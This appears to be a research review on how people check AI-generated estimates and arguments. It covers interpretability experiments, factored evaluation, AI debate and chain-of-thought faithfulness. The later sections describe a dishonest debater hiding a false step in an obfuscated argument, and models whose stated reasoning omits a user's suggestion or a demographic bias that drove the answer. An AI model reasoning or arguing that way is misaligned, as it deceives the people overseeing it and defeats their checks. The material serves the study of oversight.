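An AI is less likely than a person to mistype a number. But *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that it can make systematic errors and repeat them. The paper also warns that people find a spreadsheet's structure harder to inspect when they generated its formulas without understanding them. If that is right, AI removes some of the slips inspectors are best at catching and leaves them with more of the logic errors and omissions they tend to miss.

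Business users who check an AI's analysis miss many errors even when they expect mistakes. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses that Llama 3.1, a language model much weaker than today's best, had produced from a television company's sales data. They read a plain-language description of the method and results and never saw the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The group didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

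Many of the flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. When asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. Most people didn't object when the AI ignored the season in explaining peaks in sales, though marketers know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu found that people flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. Nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to the data but hadn't.

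Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to notice in paragraphs of text, so they ran a second survey with 18 people and divided the answers into clearly marked steps. This nearly tests whether a breakdown helps an auditor, although the steps were parts of a method, not factors in an estimate. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. This was the only flaw that people noticed much more often. The evidence is also thin, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The second survey also used new people and new AI answers, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

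Some people also saw two alternatives to each step, such as another way to measure a model's errors. Only four of the nine people in this group noticed the problem with the price, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, and those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives made people think harder, but call this early evidence.

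*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, a tool that explains an AI agent's work inside the spreadsheet and lets people explore other ways of doing it. The 16 participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with an ordinary AI assistant. Their task success rates were similar, at 53% with Pista and 50% with the ordinary assistant. The clearest difference was in their opinions of the tools. They rated Pista significantly more helpful and spoke of growing trust in it, while they repeatedly described the ordinary assistant as a "black box". The issue counts don't include the problems people missed, so they can't establish whether the extra trust was justified.

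## Apartment prices predicted by a model with visible coefficients

The inspectors in the spreadsheet experiments knew that they were looking for mistakes. Someone who asks an AI for a number usually just wants to use it, and will catch a mistake only if something looks odd. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something close to this situation in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model, and only some of them could see how the model calculated its predictions. In three of the four experiments, those who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model's largest mistake.

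### A price built from bathrooms and floor area

The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Its simpler version uses two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This is an additive decomposed estimate. Its factors are an amount for the bathrooms, an amount for the floor area and a fixed deduction. Here are its predictions for three one-bedroom apartments:

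| Apartment | Bathrooms | Floor area | Deduction | Prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 750 sq ft | $350,000 | $750,000 | −$260,000 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft (apartment 11) | $700,000 | $750,000 | −$260,000 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft (apartment 12) | $1,050,000 | $726,000 | −$260,000 | $1,516,000 | none |

The first prediction is almost exactly right. The second apartment has one more bathroom in the same space, so the model adds $350,000, but the apartment sold for $200,000 less than the first. The prediction is 1.8 times the sale price, nearly as large an error as in the tilted bicycle estimate. The researchers invented the third apartment, so it has no sale price. The model would have priced it at $816,000 with a single bathroom.

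An extra bathroom usually comes with extra bedrooms, so $350,000 per bathroom presumably works for ordinary apartments. The model doesn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it adds the same amount for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Every line of the calculation looks fine because the apartment does have three bathrooms, the coefficient suits most of the market and the sum is correct. To find the fault, a person has to connect the $1,050,000 for bathrooms with the single bedroom, which isn't in the formula.

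### What people did with the overpriced apartments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups each saw a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients, and a fifth group had no model. All five groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The groups with hidden coefficients therefore had more information than an official who gets only a figure from an AI. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment except apartment 11.

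People practised on ten apartments with known sale prices, then went through twelve more, with the two unusual ones last. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients (p = 0.5). People with a model estimated prices better than those without one but worse than the model alone, so following its predictions more closely would have improved their estimates.

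On apartment 12, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The effect was small. The paper's statistical tables imply an average gap of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States. It found the same effect (p < 0.001), with a gap of about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000. People with no model gave lower estimates for apartment 12 than people with one, so the model's prediction had raised estimates whether or not people saw its coefficients.

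For apartment 11, visible coefficients made no significant difference in either experiment to deviation, the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction. But prediction error, the distance between the person's estimate and the sale price, was larger with visible coefficients in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008).

These results are hard to reconcile. If a person's estimate lies between the sale price and the model's prediction, moving it closer to one moves it equally far from the other. The two measures should therefore produce similar results unless many estimates fell outside that range. Apartment 12 is the better evidence that visible coefficients keep people close to a bad prediction, although the exact size of that prediction's error is unknown.

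### Making one's own estimate first

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about any model. They then saw the apartments again, with the model's predictions and a reminder of their own first estimates. This time, visible coefficients made no significant difference on either unusual apartment (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that people who saw coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. They suggest that people who price an apartment themselves are more likely to notice when it has more bathrooms than bedrooms.

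That would suggest that an official benefits from writing down factors before reading the AI's. But the improvement was found by comparing separate experiments, which also differed in other ways. People in the third experiment practised on three apartments instead of ten, and they no longer had to guess what the model would predict. Nobody has randomly assigned people to estimate first or second in this task, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

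In a pilot for the same experiment, people estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients soon gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the model's figure of $350,000 per bathroom and were using it themselves. Officials who check a batch of related AI estimates should therefore write down their own factors for the whole batch before opening any of the estimates.

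People also give up much of their own estimate once they see another figure. In a pathology task described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved on average about half the way (0.51) from their own number to the AI's, and further under time pressure. The official in the bicycle example likewise lost most of the warning by going halfway to the AI's factors. To avoid this, the official can note how far apart the two totals are before revising anything.

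### A note about the bathrooms

The fourth experiment tested whether people had failed to notice the strange layouts. All 800 participants were given the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and did not have to guess its predictions. They priced apartment 12 and an even stranger made-up apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the model predicted $1,140,000. For these two apartments, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account.

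Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected both predictions less than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for each). The message led people to correct more overall and removed the gap between visible and hidden coefficients on apartment 12 (p = 0.996). On the smaller apartment, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.101), though it may not have been zero.

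The researchers knew where the mistake was, and their message named the two features that caused it. An official checking an AI's estimate would not have that help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag unusual cases. This could catch an apartment with too many bathrooms, but it would miss a coefficient that is wrong for every apartment, because no single case would stand out. A bias in an AI's estimate could easily be of this kind.

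*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that directing people's attention helped more than showing them a list. In the study, 421 people guessed house prices in Ames, Iowa, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's. With the better-informed of two AIs, revising cut the average error by 5.96 percentage points when people saw only the prediction. The cut was no larger, at 5.88 points, when they also saw a list of how many dollars each feature had added or subtracted, but it rose to 6.94 points when the list highlighted the features on which the AI had information that people lacked. However, these highlights showed people where to trust the AI, not where to distrust it, which is what an auditor needs to know.

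### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people, who then had less attention left for the apartment and so missed the mismatch between its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimates while looking at their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those who saw the coefficients had guessed its high price fairly accurately. The others had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Their low guesses then helped by keeping their final estimates lower. But the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guesses, so this kind of anchoring can't fully explain it.

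Overload is consistent with the fourth experiment and with a pattern the researchers noticed afterwards in the first two. On ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than the other groups that had a model, and were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

Overload may not be why people missed the strange layouts. Two coefficients and a deduction are not much to read. If overload were the cause, people should have missed the layouts much more often with eight coefficients than with two, but the number of features had no strong effect on how well they corrected the mistakes. The researchers also didn't measure what people looked at. The red message may have worked by hinting that the prediction was wrong, whether or not people were overloaded.

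The coefficients might also make a bad price look justified. Anyone who wonders why the model prices a one-bedroom apartment at $1.5 million can see that it adds $350,000 for each of the three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones. The second experiment found no significant difference.

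Studies that asked people about their workload give mixed support to the overload account. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, the most detailed explanations increased mental demand. But in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), none of the formats tested raised the overall load, and people found the task less mentally demanding with explanations than without. Perhaps only longer explanations add to people's workload.

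*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that trust is part of the problem. Its 200 participants judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that it made clear mistakes. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had contributed to the answer, and they found the AI more transparent.

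People who found the AI transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to switch from a correct judgment to a wrong AI answer. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more of these switches. Explanations may therefore both help and harm the same person. The evidence for these opposing effects is weaker than the experiment's design suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task.

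### How the task differed from an audit

The apartment study used lay people from an online platform and paid them $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy. Nobody asked them to look for faults. An official who suspects a figure is wrong has more reason to study its factors than these participants did, and may know the subject better.

The researchers themselves were such motivated readers. They saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments to expose this weakness. They say this would have been harder if the model's coefficients had been hidden. The coefficients therefore helped people who were deliberately looking for a way to make the model fail, even though they distracted casual users.

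The model was also simpler than a language model. It applied the same formula to every apartment, so people could get used to it, whereas a language model can choose new factors for each question and argue for them in words. Nobody had deliberately introduced the model's mistakes, either. If someone had skewed the estimates by raising the coefficient to $500,000, a person who knew the market might have objected as soon as they saw it, but the experiments didn't test this.

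### Later studies of numerical predictions

More recent experiments with conventional models have mostly found that showing the parts of a prediction makes little difference to accuracy. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined earlier studies of classification tasks. It found that people did better with explainable AI, but the explanations were not the decisive reason.

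In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals with a model that adds up separate effects for factors such as temperature, wind and time of day. People who had seen graphs of these effects were off by 109 bicycles on average, compared with 116 for people who hadn't, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). They were also not significantly more likely to choose the model over their own judgment (64% against 60%). The graphs may help, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that it would take about 1,300 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. People saw the graphs only once, before they started, and were not shown a breakdown of each forecast.

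Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, got a similar result with 236 people and Dutch house prices. Showing how important each feature was had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people relied on the AI rather than themselves. Explanations that gave ranges of feature values, such as floor area, for which the AI would have predicted a price €50,000 lower did better on both measures. An official could similarly ask an AI which values of its factors would lower its estimate by a given amount. But the study didn't vary how accurate the model was, so it's unclear whether the extra reliance was justified.

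Unlike these three sources, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people could find a fault, in a preliminary study with 42 people. The study used a bicycle-rental model deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made implausible forecasts, such as more rentals in strong wind. Participants knew the model was imperfect, saw how each feature contributed to its forecasts, and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model.

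But when participants had to pick, from six options, the feature range where the model went badly wrong, they were right only about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. People can evidently improve on a flawed estimate without being able to locate the flaw. Everyone in the study saw the contributions, so it can't show whether seeing them helped. The feedback alone may have been enough for participants to beat the model.

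Interviews suggest that one reason people miss faults in a visible list is that they check whether each factor raises or lowers the price, but not by how much. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud while using explanations that estimate a house's price by adjusting the known prices of similar houses. One participant would only "check whether the adjustment direction makes sense" and then accept the system's price. This check would not catch a value of $350,000 for a third bathroom, since more bathrooms do raise an apartment's price. Another participant, who was predicting salaries, looked more closely and objected that the system gave too much weight to education for someone with 25 years of experience.

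A visible part can also mislead people who notice that it is wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines AI systems that first detect features people can name and then base their answer on them. An exploratory analysis suggests that people sometimes rejected correct answers when the system got these features wrong. They seemed to do this less when they could correct the features themselves. An official who finds a bad factor in an AI's estimate should likewise replace it and recompute the total before rejecting the estimate.

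## Arguments about film reviews judged one step at a time

Under factored cognition, each person sees only one piece of an argument, unlike someone inspecting a spreadsheet, who can see all of it. If people can check arguments this way, a crowd could check every step of an AI's reasoning even when it is too long for any one person to read. In January 2020 Ought, the nonprofit behind Stuhlmüller's talk on factored cognition, published a test of this idea, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues). The test involved no AI, and the arguments were about film reviews, not numbers.

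### One judge for each step

An Ought employee, the "expert," read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. In both cases, the expert then argued for the claim with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert, also an employee who had read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step. The arguments for false claims were deliberate attempts to support something untrue, so they resemble a tilted estimate more than the planted spreadsheet errors do.

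The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and rated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and rated how likely the subclaim was. Ought calls this two-layer structure a depth-2 tree. At depth 1 the quotations support the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judge sees only the claim.

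At least four judges rated each step from 0% to 100%, and Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to turn their ratings into a verdict. A step passes if the rating at the chosen percentile exceeds the threshold. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 50th percentile is 25% and the 25th is 17.5%, so a low percentile gives more weight to the doubters.

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in the argument for it passed. This rule makes longer arguments less likely to pass, even when they are sound. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, and the steps are judged independently, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time.

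### Results that depend on the settings

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The trees had 207 steps at depth 2, and judges gave 2,722 ratings across the three depths. The median rating of the bare claims was 50%, whether they were true or false, and judges who had to choose between true and false were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims.

At depth 2, Ought's best setting accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. That is a precision of 0.91, precision being the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall, the share of true claims that get accepted, was only 0.42, because the same setting rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Other settings did much worse on precision:

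| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is a small improvement. The settings with high precision are extremely strict. Each tree had about 32 ratings, so the 1st percentile is roughly the lowest rating, and one very sceptical judge could get a tree rejected.

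Ought chose the best setting after seeing the ratings, by looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.80. This kind of search can find a setting that looks good only by chance. That apparently happened at depth 0, where the judges were guessing but one setting accepted two claims, both true, for a precision of 1.0.

The depth-2 result is harder to dismiss. If Ought had fixed the setting in advance, guesswork would have produced a split as good as ten to one less than one time in 500. But Ought tried many settings, which raised the chance of a lucky result by an unknown amount. A fair test would require choosing the settings on one batch of claims and applying them to another. The strict settings also depend on how many people rated each step, because the lowest of ten ratings tends to be lower than the lowest of four, and Ought didn't keep the number of raters equal.

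Ought itself calls the method brittle. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average rating above 50%, even those with false claims. Their ratings still differed somewhat between false and true cases. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, the lowest-scoring step fell below 25% in nine of the false cases and only one of the true ones.

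Depth 1, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, did nearly as well as depth 2, so the experiment doesn't show that more splitting helps. No group of judges read a whole tree, so the results also can't show whether judging steps in isolation is better or worse than reading the argument from start to finish, as someone auditing an AI's estimate normally would.

### How false claims got through

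To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that passed at this setting, although the published precision implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. Eight also had steps that were still complicated after the argument was split.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims was that the reviewer was glad about its politics, though together they seem to establish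 the claim. The second expert couldn't point out this gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation could show that a subclaim was missing. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, but had not tried it.

Quotations also misled judges who lacked the rest of the review. Ought describes cases in which a claim looks more than 60% likely from a short quotation alone but less than 10% likely in context. For instance, a reviewer's sarcastic "kids" can be mistaken for a statement about age.

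The same setting rejected 12 true claims. The experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing evidence contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a paragraph as a whole conveys that a film is good but no single sentence does.

### From quotations to factors

A numerical factor usually needs less context than a quotation from a review, which may be ironic. Someone who has never seen the rest of the coffee-cup estimate can look for a survey to check whether half of residents buy takeaway coffee. Ought suggested arguments about arithmetic as a simpler task to try next. Probabilities in a staged forecast are more like quotations, because a judge who sees only the fifth stage has to be told what the first four assume.

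Judging whether subclaims are enough to establish the main claim is like judging whether four factors, if all are correct, give the number of bicycle repairs. The version that left out hire bicycles would give the wrong number even if every factor were correct. Someone who sees only "repairs per bicycle" can't notice the omission. Checking the whole list makes it possible to notice, but the film judges did badly at this kind of task, as did people who looked at incomplete fault trees.

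The weakest-link rule works poorly for numerical estimates. It amounts to approving factors one by one, so it would tend to miss a bias spread across several of them. An auditor could still use the breakdown without the rule, by having separate people each estimate one factor without seeing the AI's value, then multiplying their answers and comparing the result with the AI's total. These people's errors would probably be more independent than those of one official who cycles to work. Ought's experiment didn't test anything like this.

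Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with deeper trees and much longer texts. By December 2020 it was testing a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, according to *Ought*, an index of posts about the organisation.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In an earlier Ought experiment, people solved problems in pieces rather than checking them. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler in late 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

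The result was better than it sounds. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so many attempts stopped early. Goldhaber later said the experiment did little to settle the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result.

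The longest relay is more informative about auditing. Forty-one players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total and made real progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end. Goldhaber and Evans think ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large problem. A participant recalled that players did best when someone had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. If that holds more generally, people may need more context to find a fault than to build one part of a solution.

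### Whether hard tasks split at all

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), which he presents as deliberately one-sided, that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He saw the relay as confirming what any office worker already knows. In his example, a business owner who knows what the business needs writes a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better one. Companies have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries, but he thinks they have found no general solution. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but objects that an alignment strategy built on splitting problems needs almost every subproblem to split, because one that doesn't could ruin the result.

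The most detailed reply to his post came from a defender of factored cognition, who argued that AI systems differ from office workers. Copies of one model would have less office politics, and developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it for every copy, whereas a company must train each employee. Wentworth accepted the second point and wanted researchers to test it. He doubted the first because the startups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though everyone wanted the same thing. Before anyone played the relay, the defender had also predicted that ten-minute turns would fail on a hard problem because explaining things takes so long. On that view, the relay's failure is weak evidence about longer turns or practised teams.

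Another commenter, an engineer, said his teams needed overlapping knowledge because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and nobody who knew only about lasers would have thought of that.

Most of this dispute is about solving problems. Wentworth's argument applies less to an official who receives a finished list of four factors, because the official doesn't have to split the problem up. It applies more to the AI's choice of breakdown, and to a long estimate in which different people check different parts. For example, the person checking "bicycles per person" and the person checking "repairs per bicycle" could each assume that the other's factor covers hire bicycles.

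### Flaws that nobody can locate

In debate, a procedure from AI safety research, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges who is right. The debaters break the dispute into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can settle. The judge doesn't have to check every step, because the honest debater points out the flaw in the other's argument.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried this with people debating physics questions and found that the honest debater often can't point to the false step. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which almost every step is true and neither side knows which one is false. They call this an obfuscated argument. For example, suppose a debater claims that an enormous number has no factors, when a reliable test shows that it does. The debater argues that it has no factor below X and none above X. At least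 one of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could tell which would already have done much of the work of factoring the number.

A dishonest debater can repeat the trick by defending each statement with two more. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, every claim splits in two at each round, so ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which sounds like quibbling. A dishonest debater can raise the same complaint against a long argument that is entirely sound, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

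Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, though they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. An estimate with four factors is short enough. A spreadsheet with thousands of linked cells may be too long, but it can still be robust if it mostly adds up small independent amounts, since one wrong amount would barely change the total.

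### Replies from debate theory

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in plain language, so each can search the other's for contradictions. Barnes and Christiano's team agreed that this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write out. A formal version called doubly-efficient debate has the same benefit and the same limit.

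*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits claims into parts but changes who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither AI can find it, the prover can't do this reliably, so the estimator wins on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three team members found and fixed.

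The drawback is that an honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. A forecast with many stages is similarly sensitive. If each of ten stages has a probability of 95%, the product is about 60%, and lowering each to 90% reduces it to about 35%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust conclusions that are this sensitive to many imprecise judgments. We don't yet know how many important questions have stable arguments.

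*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a question at all, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Making a question a thousand times longer would add only about ten bits, times a constant. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the flaw, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

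Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, although one of them, Irving, helped invent debate and its prover-estimator version. They argue that splitting is useful only if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, the same condition MacGregor and Armstrong set for factors. They consider it an open question how often AI safety research meets this condition.

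They also object that existing procedures don't have a good way to recombine uncertain pieces whose errors are related. Ten research papers may each suggest that an AI is safe, but if all ten rest on one mistaken assumption, they provide far less evidence than ten independent papers. Judges who each see only one paper can't notice that the assumption is shared. The same problem would arise with the two bicycle factors that rely on the same survey of cycling clubs.

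### Recent tests with human judges

Newer experiments have mostly had people judge whole debates, not single steps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Participants who instead questioned a single AI assigned to argue for one of the statements did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain is encouraging, but the final score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People started below 50%, so much of the gain came from correcting mistaken beliefs.

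Combining several judges' opinions helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups read a debate and cast weighted votes. Ought also combined several people's ratings, but its best settings gave the most skeptical judge a veto.

The single AI in this comparison was a weak baseline because it argued for the wrong statement as often as the right one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger baseline, letting people freely consult a capable model that was usually right. Across two studies, the forms of extra assistance it tested gave people no overall advantage over open consultation. It also reports finding no published test in which human judges did better with any such procedure than by openly consulting a modern frontier model. An official who can question an AI about its estimate already has something close to open consultation, so a procedure for judging the factors separately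 would have to improve on that.

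## AI answers built from subquestions in separate contexts

Ought gave each of its judges one step of a finished argument. Developers can also separate the steps while the AI is still producing its answer, so that the model works out each part without seeing the rest. This is partly meant to stop the model from choosing an answer first and then writing reasoning to fit it.

Suppose the official's manager adds a remark to the question about bicycle repairs: "I'd have thought about 600,000." The AI replies that there are 0.5 bicycles per person, that 60% of them go to a shop during the year, and that each of those goes twice:

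1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 600,000

The correct factors are still 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5, so the AI's total is double the true figure, though none of its factors looks strange. The official sees the same list whether the AI estimated the factors and happened to agree with the manager or started from the manager's number and chose factors to match.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of model reasoning that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful, calls the second case post-hoc reasoning. A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, this order doesn't make the reasoning the cause of the answer. The model may already be set to answer 600,000 when it writes the first factor.

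### Two tests from 2023

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they look for signs of them in its behaviour. Lanham and colleagues do this by altering the written reasoning. In one test, they cut it off after each sentence and ask for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably made no difference. In another test, they insert a mistake. For example, a researcher could change "twice" to "six times" in the bicycle estimate. If the model still answered 600,000, the number of repairs per bicycle evidently didn't affect its answer.

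Turpin and colleagues (2023) change the question instead, adding something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user's wrong suggestion. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the addition. They found that models justified answers biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias. The manager's remark could be tested in the same way. If the AI estimates 300,000 without the remark and 600,000 with it, and the manager doesn't appear in the list of factors, then the list omits something that changed the answer.

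An AI could do well on the first test and badly on the second if its total depends closely on its stated factors but those factors depend on the manager.

### Three ways to answer a question

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied both tests to three ways of answering questions. One of its sample questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

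With ordinary chain of thought, the model reads the question, reasons step by step in whatever form it likes, and picks an answer.

With subquestions in one context, the model generates a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, then generates one about when Paramore formed and answers 2004. It then picks "yes". The original question stays in the context throughout, along with anything the user has added to it.

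The paper calls this method factored decomposition. The model first reads the question and lists subquestions without answering them. The researchers' software then gives the model each subquestion in a new context, without the original question or the other subquestions. The model can use the answers to write further subquestions. When it has enough answers, it sees the original question again with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks its final answer.

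Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
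| Change in accuracy under bias, in percentage points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering the subquestions in separate contexts lowered the model's accuracy by about four points. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than the 79.7% it scored when it saw worked examples but answered without any reasoning.

To test sensitivity to mistakes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model corrupt one reasoning step and rewrite everything after it. Most of the increase in changed answers came from the subquestion format, which tripled their share even within one context. Using separate contexts added only five percentage points. Separate contexts mattered more when the researchers cut the reasoning short. In that test, the sensitivity scores were 10.8 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 11.7 for subquestions in one context and 20.5 for subquestions in separate contexts.

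The bias figures in the table average the effects of two kinds of bias. The first, a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always "A", barely affected any of the three methods. Nearly all of the effect came from the second, in which a user suggested a wrong answer. This suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 with subquestions in one context, and 9.2 with subquestions in separate contexts. It lowered accuracy by 16.6 points when the model answered from examples without reasoning, so writing out its reasoning in a single context made the model more susceptible to the suggestion.

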